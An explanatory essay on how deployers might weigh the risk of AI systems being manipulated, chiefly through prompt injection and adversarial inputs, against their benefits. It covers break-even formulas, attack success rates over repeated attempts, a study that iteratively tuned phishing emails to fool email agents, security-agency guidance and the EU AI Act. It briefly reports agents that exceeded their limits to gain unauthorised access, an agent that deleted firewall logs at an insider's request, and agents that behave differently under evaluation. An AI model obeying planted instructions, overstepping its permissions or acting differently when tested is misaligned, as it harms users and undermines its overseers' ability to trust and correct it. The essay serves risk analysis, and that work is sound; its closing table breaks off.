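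Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, they would roughly triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. The archive's snapshots also vary in size by up to half, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for this.

The finding that attacks are crude warrants similar caution, because a search that starts with well-known phrases will mostly find people who use them. The archive also leaves out most social media and can't contain private emails, where an attacker might target a particular company. Most importantly, Google counted planted instructions, which do no harm until an AI system reads and obeys them.

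In the same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) also concluded that text meant to interfere with language models is already present on the web. The paper describes this text as a growing source of tension between automated systems and the sites they use. This fits Google's finding that many site owners want to influence AI systems or keep them out, which is different from wanting to rob the people who use those systems.

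### What the incident counts include

Existing databases fall far short of recording how many people each kind of manipulation has harmed. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers only 32 AI security incidents, even after combining earlier reports with newly collected ones. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor of AI incidents. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) plot the monitor's totals, with separate lines for incidents involving AI agents and those with a security label. They report that agent incidents are increasing and that a significant fraction are security-related, but they also write that research on attacks has produced "relatively few documented operational incidents".

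A rising total is hard to interpret, partly because it mixes different problems. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Those incidents count as harm involving AI, but they don't involve an outsider fooling an agent. In some of the security incidents, attackers exploit ordinary software flaws. The total would also rise as more companies use agents, even if each agent became safer.

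Many reports of AI failures describe only the harm and not any attacker's actions, so readers can't tell manipulation from ordinary error. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, complained that the collection of AI security incidents lacked practical standards. Nearly two years later, Pustozerova and colleagues found that there was still no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the main requirements for those systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so better figures may be years away.

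### Does a short list of cases mean a low risk?

A short list of known cases is weak evidence of low risk, because victims probably often don't notice that someone has fooled their system. A CV that a hidden instruction pushed through to interview looks like any other successful CV. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their machine learning systems. Records can also disappear too soon. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

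If a system handles n inputs without a failure, a standard rule puts its true failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A company that knows of no successful injection in the 10,000 emails its assistant has read could therefore put the rate below 3 in 10,000, provided it would have noticed every success. If it would notice only one in ten, the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000, and the assistant may already have obeyed up to 30 planted instructions. The rule also assumes that future attackers will behave like past ones.

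The published figures are not enough to calculate even a rough rate of harm, because they lack a denominator. Ten known incidents would be a rate of 1% among 1,000 exposed systems, but one in a million among ten million. Neither the incident databases nor the studies described here give the number of exposed systems, the number of manipulated inputs those systems receive, or the share of those inputs that succeed.

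A better argument for low risk is that attackers usually have easier methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model. Unlike a short list of incidents, this preference gives a reason to expect attacks on models to be rare. It also matters for deployment, because a thief who fools an AI system adds little to the total harm if he would otherwise have stolen the same money by phishing.

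However, the argument works only if manipulation is relatively difficult and the attacker has another way to get what he wants. Hiding a line of text in a CV takes almost no effort, and a weak applicant has few easier ways to get an interview. The difficulty and rewards of an attack also change over time. Google says that, in the past, a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably, so there was little point in attacking it. It expects attacks to become more common because today's systems can do more and because attackers are starting to use AI agents to automate their own work. A 32% rise from an unknown starting point is weak support for this forecast, but the forecast is still a good reason not to judge the risk from agents in 2026 by the low counts from 2022 or 2023.

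Deployers can gather some of the missing evidence by checking their own systems. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of outputs, which puts a probable upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If careful reviewers check 1,000 outputs and find no manipulation, the rate is probably below 0.3%. That may be enough for a system whose mistakes are easy to correct. If a single successful attack could be disastrous, a deployer might want evidence that the rate is below one in a million, which would require reviewers to check about three million outputs without finding any manipulation.

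## How can the harm be weighed against the benefit?

A deployer can start by comparing the average gain from using a system with the average loss from manipulation. The result usually depends most on how much harm a successful manipulation does, which can range from a few dollars to a death. Averages also leave out important factors, such as how attackers behave and who suffers the harm.

### A break-even rule

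The rule in this section is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose a company is considering an AI system for requests that its staff now handle. Let g be the gain from each use compared with leaving the work to staff, p the share of uses in which someone tries to manipulate the system, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the harm from each successful attempt.

Manipulation succeeds in a share ps of all uses. Each success costs c, and the company also misses out on the gain g. The other uses each bring in g, so the average net gain per use is

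(1 − ps)g − psc = g − ps(g + c).

The company benefits on average if this is above zero. The largest share of attacked uses that it can tolerate is therefore

p* = g / (s(g + c)).

If the system saves $0.50 per request, half of all attacks succeed, and each success costs the company $20 (perhaps an undeserved refund), the break-even share of requests that are attacks, p*, is about 4.9%. Below that share, the company saves money overall. If each success costs $100,000, p* falls to about 1 in 100,000.

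| Harm from each success | p* if half of attempts succeed | p* if 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4.9% | No limit |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

"No limit" means that the system would pay for itself even if every request were an attack.

When c is much larger than g, halving the harm raises p* about as much as halving the success rate. The harm is often easier to reduce. Developers may need years to make a model much harder to fool, but a shop can set a $20 cap on automatic refunds in an afternoon.

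The rule is least useful when the stakes are high, because p* is then too small to check. If an audit of 1,000 outputs finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.3%, which is easily good enough for the $20 case. In the $100,000 case, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs.

The company also has to include everyone's losses in c. If an email assistant leaks customers' private messages, most of the harm falls on the customers. A company that counts only its own losses will deploy systems that do more harm than good.

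### Choosing between an ordinary model and a robust one

The company might also be able to buy a model that is harder to fool but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues worked out when this is worthwhile. In their calculation, the ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust model's accuracy is lower by z. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. The average costs per prediction are then

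ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

The robust model adds c_n(1 − p)z to the cost of ordinary mistakes and takes c_a p(A − z) off the cost of attacks. These amounts are equal when

z* = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p).

This is the most accuracy that the company should give up. (The simplified equation that Raff and colleagues print omits a factor of z, so this formula comes from their full equation.)

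Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and errors on attacks and on ordinary inputs are equally harmful. A robust model is then worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. This result supports Raff and colleagues' view that most companies don't need a robust model.

However, they accept that equal costs are unrealistic. If a bank approves an ordinary loan by mistake, the borrower may still repay it, or a court may force him to, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose about 48 points and still break even.

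Nobody should want a loan model that is right only 47% of the time. The formula ranks it above the ordinary model because attacks would account for about 95% of the ordinary model's costs, so nearly anything that stops them looks good by comparison. The formula compares only these two models, and the company might do better to use neither.

A more realistic value for z is 8.52 points, the average loss Bunzel found in robust ImageNet models. With A at 95% and p at 1%, that loss is worthwhile only if an attack does about ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, it has to do about 100 times as much harm.

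Real robust models also do worse under attack than Raff and colleagues assume. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison got 62% of attacked images right, which raises the ratio from ten to about 14. But ordinary models don't always fail under attack. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

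Another disadvantage of the robust model is that it takes more computation to train, though estimates of how much more vary widely. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues put it at nine times for a typical search. The company does this extra computation once per training run, so it matters much less for a system that makes millions of predictions.

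### Repeated attempts

Both calculations treat an attack as a single event. If an attacker can try k times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

This formula gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each. Tests of prompt injection show that the chance of at least one success rises with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

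The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one such test of a model that the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2025. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test with attacks that Anthropic says had already worked on several models. In July 2026 Anthropic published results from a newer test in Claude Opus 5's system card (the safety report issued with a model). That test used different attacks, so the first two rows of the table aren't comparable with the others.

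| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the danger because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If ten attempts on a task have failed, the eleventh will probably fail too. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all of them on one task, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

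The average attack success rate would badly mislead a deployer whose use resembles a task where attacks succeed more often. It helps to ask a supplier what share of attempts succeeded and on what share of tasks at least one attempt did. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded on 13 of the 40 tasks.

Attack success rates vary with the setting and the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Switching models could therefore change the success rate more than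 years of work on a single model.

Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to misbehave. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. A deployer that expects only casual attackers can reasonably use a lower s than one that expects professionals.

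The number of attacks in a supplier's test is a poor guide to how thorough the test was. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes researchers using two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against new attacks on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11.

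The researchers blame this partly on tools that keep rewording one trick. Forty tasks is a small test, although the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups they tried. If the researchers are right, thousands of attacks may amount to only a few independent tests.

### One trick that works on every copy

Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1% chance of falling for a certain fraudulent email. If all of them receive it and decide independently, it will fool about ten, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI system that also has a 1% chance of being fooled. If the copies all respond identically, the email will fool either all of them or none. The average is still ten, but a company that can absorb ten frauds in a day might not survive 1,000.

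The attacker can also make the average result worse by testing different emails on his own copy of the system and sending the one that works to everybody. With clerks, fooling one person is much weaker evidence that the same email will fool the next.

This example exaggerates the difference. Copies of a language model don't all respond identically, because their outputs usually include some randomness and companies give them different instructions and safeguards. Staff with the same training can also make the same mistake. But the danger is real for widely used systems. Anthropic warns that one instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a victim.

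Correlated failure matters most when many deployers use the same model. Each may judge its own risk acceptable, but together they create a target worth far more effort to attack than any one of them alone.

### Attackers respond to the payoff

The break-even rule treats p as fixed, but attackers choose their targets, so p depends on the system's weaknesses and on what there is to steal. Raff and colleagues note that criminals are less likely to target a model that a company uses only internally than a customer-facing fraud detector.

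Suppose a malicious email costs an attacker one cent to send, works once in 1,000 times, and earns him $100 when it works. Each email brings in ten cents on average, so he will send as many as he can. If the developer cuts the success rate to 1 in 20,000, each email brings in only half a cent, which is less than it costs to send, and he has no financial reason to continue. A modest improvement that leaves the attack profitable may hardly reduce the number of attempts, but a slightly larger one could end most of them.

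Limiting what the system can give away works the same way. It lowers c, and it may also lower p because attackers have less to gain. The effect on p is weaker for people who want to embarrass a company or hurt a particular person, since they aren't after money.

A trial period can also be misleading. A chatbot that 200 customers use for a month may attract no attacks because attacking it isn't worth anyone's time. The same chatbot could attract many once it serves a million customers and can issue refunds.

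### Harm that nobody can undo

An average treats one loss of $2 million as equal to 100,000 losses of $20, but they are very different for a small company. Suppose the company has $1 million in reserve and uses a system 100,000 times a year, gaining $0.50 each time. Each use has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $2 million loss. The yearly gain is $50,000 and the average yearly loss is $20,000, so deployment is profitable on average. But the company also has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each year, or about 18% over 20 years.

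The company might be able to insure against its losses, if an insurer will cover the risk, but insurance can't bring back a patient who has died or make leaked medical records private again. A deployer can also learn from reversible errors in time to prevent more of them, while anything it learns from an irreversible disaster comes too late for the victim. These are reasons to require a wider margin than the break-even rule does when harm is permanent.

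### Compared with what?

People can be fooled too. If staff would fall for a share h of the same attempts, the deployer should count only the extra harm that the AI system causes. The average net gain then becomes

g(1 − ps) − p(s − h)c.

If the system and the staff are equally easy to fool, manipulation gives almost no reason to prefer the staff. If the staff are harder to fool but still fallible, their mistakes change the calculation less. In the $100,000 example, where s is 50%, the tolerable share of attacks rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 60,000 if staff would fall for 20% of the attempts.

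Phishing offers the most direct comparison between people and AI agents. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% for people in controlled simulations, and above 97% for AI email agents under the worst instructions tested. The comparison is unfair to the agents because the researchers deliberately looked for instructions that would make them fail. The rate for people also depends on the emails. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites research in which people clicked on 46.67% of phishing emails that AI agents had written.

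How well agents detect phishing also depends on the quality of the email. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six agents on phishing emails from old public collections, and they caught every one. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing such emails, keeping the changes that fooled a particular agent more often. Another model rejected batches that seemed unrealistic. The emails relied on ordinary persuasion, with no planted commands. In one, a supposed colleague discussed a software project and asked the recipient to reply with an access code.

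Tan and colleagues combined the agents' failures into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on the model's unrevised emails and 0.95 on the tailored ones, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In an evaluation of nine agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

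The people and the agents saw different emails, and clicking a link is not the same as handing over an access code, so these numbers don't establish that people are two or three times harder to fool. The agents in *AgentPhishing* also chose actions and drafted replies without carrying them out. A deployer would learn more by sending the same realistic emails to its staff and to the proposed agent.

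*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) argues that web agents lack human psychological weaknesses but have structural flaws of their own. If so, a person who checks an agent's decisions could catch some attacks that fool the agent, even if that person would do the whole job no better than the agent.

People have a much clearer advantage with images, though alterations designed to fool computer models can also affect them. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that such alterations made certain mistakes more likely when volunteers saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to decide which of two altered pictures looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very faint.

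These studies suggest that people share some of the models' sensitivity, but people showed only a small bias in a forced choice, which is very different from a model confidently calling a panda a gibbon. A deployer replacing a person who looks at pictures should therefore set h close to zero for this kind of attack, and credit the AI system only for its other advantages, such as speed or fewer ordinary mistakes.

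### The cost of delay

A deployer that waits for a safer system gives up the benefits of the current one in the meantime. Suppose a system would prevent 100 deaths a year by making better decisions in ordinary use, while manipulation of it would cause ten. A year's delay would then lead to 90 more deaths than deployment. The deployer may still find delay easier to defend, because people could identify the ten victims, while the 100 people saved would probably never know that the system had helped them.

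If the current system already does more good than harm, the deployer can use it now and replace it later, so the prospect of a better system is not in itself a reason to wait. Delay makes more sense when the harm is permanent, when the system would be hard to withdraw once staff have lost the skills to work without it, or when a short wait would provide much better evidence about p or s.

A limited release lets the deployer get some of the benefit sooner and learn how the system behaves, while exposing fewer people to possible harm. However, the deployer will learn more about ordinary mistakes than about attacks, because a small release may not interest attackers.

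### Is a positive average enough?

Some people would deploy any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, as long as the estimates include everyone affected. Under this rule, a life saved by better decisions in ordinary use counts as much as a life lost through manipulation, and one frightening demonstration is not enough reason to reject a useful system.

The main difficulty is that small gains to many people can outweigh a terrible loss to one. Suppose 30 million people each save $0.50 by using a system that is expected to cause one death. If the deployer values a life at $10 million, the total gain of $15 million justifies the death. Defenders of expected benefit can reply that each user gains $0.50 in exchange for a 1 in 30 million chance of dying, valued at about $0.33 on the same basis. People accept similar bargains whenever they drive to a cheaper shop. This reply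 is good only when the people who save the money also bear the risk.

Others favour precaution when the possible harm is severe and nobody knows how likely it is. In the $100,000 example, suppose the deployer knows only that p is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The system gains almost $0.50 per use at the low end of that range and loses about $4.50 per use at the high end. A deployer who refuses to use it gives up at most $0.50 per use and avoids a much larger possible loss.

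The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of precaution rule out every option, because refusing to act is also risky. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic system may leave patients with overworked doctors who miss more diseases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that precaution should apply only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and there is relatively little to lose by avoiding them. An agent that saves its user a few minutes a day but could empty his bank account might meet these conditions. A diagnostic system in a hospital without enough doctors probably wouldn't, because patients could die without it.

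Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, argues that everyone has a basic right not to have others impose risks on them, so a large total benefit is not enough to justify exposing people to a risk. Suppose a company saves money by letting an AI agent read its customers' emails. If someone tricks the agent into leaking them, the victims may include a customer's relative who never dealt with the company and gained nothing from the agent.

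A strict right not to be put at risk by others would prohibit nearly everything, including driving, because almost every activity puts some stranger at slight risk. Hansson accepts this and allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, tolerate some danger from ambulances and delivery vans because they also benefit from them. A company whose AI agent handles customers' messages could try to meet this standard by letting customers opt out, keeping messages about third parties away from the agent, and compensating anyone it harms. Compensation is the weakest of these measures when the manipulation is hard to notice, because neither the company nor the victim may find out that the agent leaked anything.

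## What tests have been proposed for ruling a system out?

Security agencies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed tests in words, and none of the best-known ones gives a number above which a system is too easy to fool. Some tests limit c in the break-even rule, the harm from a successful manipulation, however rarely anyone attempts one. Others start from p, the share of inputs that are attacks, and would accept a system that is easy to fool if nobody is likely to try. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and much of that judgement is left to the company that develops the system.

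Some experts have declined to propose a test. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) report on a 2022 workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. Most participants had serious reservations about using AI for at least some high-risk decisions, a category that includes decisions about housing, credit, jobs and healthcare. But Musser and colleagues write that they cannot offer a general rule for judging such uses. They expect organisations to leave systems with known weaknesses online, because a repair may require expensive retraining or may be impossible. They leave open how an organisation should choose between switching off a vulnerable system and keeping it with safeguards.

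### What if the attacker had the system's powers?

David C of the NCSC proposes that a task may not suit a language model if the system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk. If the model can use tools, such as a payment system, he advises estimating that risk by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

A shop's AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can look up any account, change delivery addresses and issue refunds fails the test, because a stranger with those powers could do a great deal of damage. If ordinary software restricts the assistant to the sender's own order and caps each refund at $20, it probably passes, because a stranger could do little more than a dishonest customer can already. The model is just as easy to fool in both cases. David C prefers safeguards of this kind to attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, with good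 reason, since nothing written in an email can change a fixed spending cap.

He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A company wouldn't let a random sender use its internal tools, so a model shouldn't have access to them while it reads that sender's email. This rule is stricter than the suitability test because it applies even when the worst outcome is mild.

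The suitability test does not make clear who has to tolerate the risk. A leak of customers' messages may be tolerable for the company but not for the customers. The test also does not account for how rare attacks are, so a deployer who follows it may reject a useful system over an attack that nobody would attempt. This omission matters less when the stakes are high, because a deployer can almost never show that attacks are rare enough to justify deployment.

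David C words the test cautiously, but he thinks ignoring it is a serious danger. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on unprotected databases, and developers adopted safer habits only after a decade of break-ins. He thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

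### A limit on what agents may do

The strictest test applies only to AI agents. In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering less risky ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

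Prompt injection is one of the agencies' reasons. A phishing email could convince an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. But the agencies worry at least as much about what an attacker can do once an attack succeeds. In one of their scenarios, a company has an agent manage its purchasing and, for convenience, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alarm because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

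In another scenario, which needs no technical skill, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent has permission to delete them, so it deletes them.

The agencies also doubt that anyone can test an agent well enough to justify trusting it with more. Test results can change with small differences in wording and may not reflect real conditions, and some agents behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies say these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, a supplier's low attack success rate does not justify exceeding the limit.

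Much of the agencies' other advice is about mistakes that are hard to undo. Organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any action for which an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want organisations to be able to reverse a completed task and to restore an earlier version of an agent that starts to misbehave. An organisation can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo a leak, which may be why the agencies exclude sensitive tasks altogether.

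The agencies set no clear condition for lifting the limit. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards "mature", which suggests the caution is temporary, but they don't explain what maturity would look like or who would declare it. They also recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages, but don't make clear whether the later stages could include more than low-risk tasks.

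The guidance also does not define "low-risk". Elsewhere it recommends that "high stakes actions" require the agreement of several agents and a person. This may refer to low-risk tasks with an occasional dangerous step. It may also be meant for organisations that ignore the low-risk limit, since the guidance acknowledges that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. A deployer considering an agent for important work could therefore cite the guidance for or against using it.

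### Is anyone likely to attack?

A deployer who follows the agencies may reject a system that nobody wants to attack. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a possible attack matters only if it is likely where people use the system.

His argument starts from what it takes to trust a model, which he defines as accepting its output without further inquiry. High accuracy isn't enough for this, because a person can be right by luck. If someone glances at a stopped clock showing 8:14 at exactly 8:14, she has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time. A minute later she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Many philosophers think knowledge has to be "safe", meaning the belief is also true in the similar situations where the person would hold it.

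Which situations count as similar depends on where the model is used. Vandenburgh imagines a model that detects Covid but also labels SARS as Covid. Doctors can rely on it in a hospital that almost never sees SARS, but not in one with many SARS patients. This holds even when the patient does have Covid, because a patient with the same result could easily have had SARS.

Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to deliberate tricks. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras and fool most visitors, but visitors to an honest zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Similarly, a model has to withstand the attacks that are likely where it is used, not every attack that researchers can devise. A deployer can also meet this requirement by keeping attackers away from the model's inputs. Vandenburgh makes an exception for cases where the deployer can't secure the inputs and the attackers are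 likely to be sophisticated, such as detecting bots on social media. In those cases, the model itself may have to be robust.

His hospital example has a useful consequence for deployers. The figure that matters is the share of attacks among inputs that produce a particular output, and this can be much higher than their share among all inputs. If p and s have the same meaning as in the break-even rule, and the system gives the output the attacker wants to a fraction r of all the other inputs, then

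share of these outputs due to attacks = ps / (ps + (1 − ps)r).

Suppose a system reads 1,000 CVs, ten of which hide an instruction to approve the applicant, and half of those instructions work. The system also approves 5% of the other 995 CVs, or about 50. Only 0.5% of all the CVs fool the system, but they make up about 9% of its approvals. Since no applicant tries to be rejected, an employer worried about manipulation needs to check only the 55 or so approved CVs.

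Vandenburgh doesn't say how likely an attack must be before it matters. His test also ignores the stakes, so it would treat a film recommendation and a drug dose alike if attacks on both were equally probable. The test only forbids relying on a system's answers without checking them, so a company that checks them can still use the system to save time.

Raff and colleagues also start from the attackers, but they classify institutions rather than uses. They make exceptions to the advice against robust models for institutions that offer attackers a large reward, supply models to other companies, or belong or sell to a government. A government may face attacks from other states, which have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. Someone who compromises a supplier's model can reach all of its customers.

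Raff and colleagues recommend that these institutions first list their models and the plausible attacks on each, and then make the most exposed models more robust. They also recommend changing procedures where this is cheaper. For example, Microsoft could have had people review the Twitter posts that Tay learned from and each updated version of Tay. This would have cost far less than building a robust Tay or dealing with the bad publicity.

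This test identifies who should pay for a robust model, but it doesn't forbid anyone from deploying an ordinary one. It also helps little with prompt injection, because no supplier sells a language model that is immune to it. Sorting by institution can also give odd results. A bank's system for sorting canteen invoices falls within the three groups, although a sensible risk assessment would exclude it. Hospitals fall outside them, because Raff and colleagues think criminals currently gain more from ransomware than from fooling a hospital's models. This is a reasonable view of how often criminals try to fool those models, but it leaves out how badly a rare attack could hurt a patient.

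### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

Of these tests, only the EU's AI Act has legal force. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices and allows "high-risk" systems on certain conditions. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, exams and policing (Annex III), and products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices (Annex I). *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU.

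Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. In the 2024 text, the provider has to do the following:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse.
2. Remove or reduce these risks through the system's design, as far as this is technically feasible.
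3. Control the risks that remain, and give deployers the information they need.
4. Test the system against measures and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance.

The residual risk must then be acceptable, for each hazard and for the system overall. If it isn't, the provider isn't allowed to sell the system for that use. But the Act contains no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't make clear who must find it acceptable. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also assesses the system itself, so a regulator might disagree only after the system is on the market. The provider might not know all the risks either. *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a University of Edinburgh article by Higham, points out that developers now commonly adapt somebody else's model and inherit its flaws.

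Article 15 deals with manipulation more directly. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist unauthorised outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err. The 2024 text doesn't name prompt injection, although an instruction hidden in a CV seems to fit that description.

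Higham objects that Article 15 sets an "impossibly high bar" if "resilient" is read literally, because a large body of experiments and some emerging theory suggest that no resilient system exists. The RobustBench results support him, since even the most robust image classifiers misjudge many altered pictures. A literal reading would therefore exclude almost every high-risk system that uses image recognition.

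The Act's wording suggests a milder reading. Article 15 also requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and it includes measures to detect and respond to attacks as well as prevent them. The duty applies to the whole system, so a provider can combine a model that is easy to fool with filters, access limits and alarms. The law's structure also supports this reading. If legislators had wanted to prohibit all these systems, they could have added them to the list of banned practices, and would have had no reason to write detailed conditions for selling them.

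The milder reading answers the objection, but it gives providers a much vaguer rule. Two companies could sell recruitment systems that are equally easy to fool, and each could argue that its safeguards are appropriate. Until regulators or courts decide some cases, a cautious provider may abandon a useful system while a less cautious competitor sells a worse one.

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. Once the European Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, and their slow progress was one of its reasons for proposing to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. A standard can specify how to test a system and what to record, but a general standard seems less able to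 set one acceptable attack success rate for both exam marking and policing.

The Commission will also issue guidelines on Article 9(10), according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In the 2024 text, Article 9(10) lets providers combine the Act's risk management with procedures they already follow under other EU laws. The guidelines may therefore reduce paperwork without defining an acceptable risk.

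None of these requirements applies to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. For now, a deployer can use Articles 9 and 15 as a list of questions for its supplier, but can't assume the supplier has had to answer them.

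### How the tests compare

An older proposal accounts more fully than any of these for what a deployer loses by not using a system. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard policy report from before the spread of AI agents, recommends an "AI suitability test" with five questions about the system's value, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by not using it, and the alternatives to AI. The result can be full use, no use, or something in between, with people making or supervising some of the decisions.

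One example in the Belfer Center's report is a military system that identifies enemy aircraft from their radar signals. Even if the army keeps its data secret, the enemy can collect the same signals from its own aircraft and use them to prepare an attack. AI may therefore be a poor choice for this task. However, the report gives no method for combining the five answers, so two deployers who agree on all of them could still reach opposite decisions.

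The tests also differ in how they treat five factors that affect the harm from manipulation:

| Test | Severity | Reversibility | Attacker's motive | Exposure to untrusted input | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C | Central, as the worst case | Not mentioned | Only for monitoring | Central | Logs of failed attempts |
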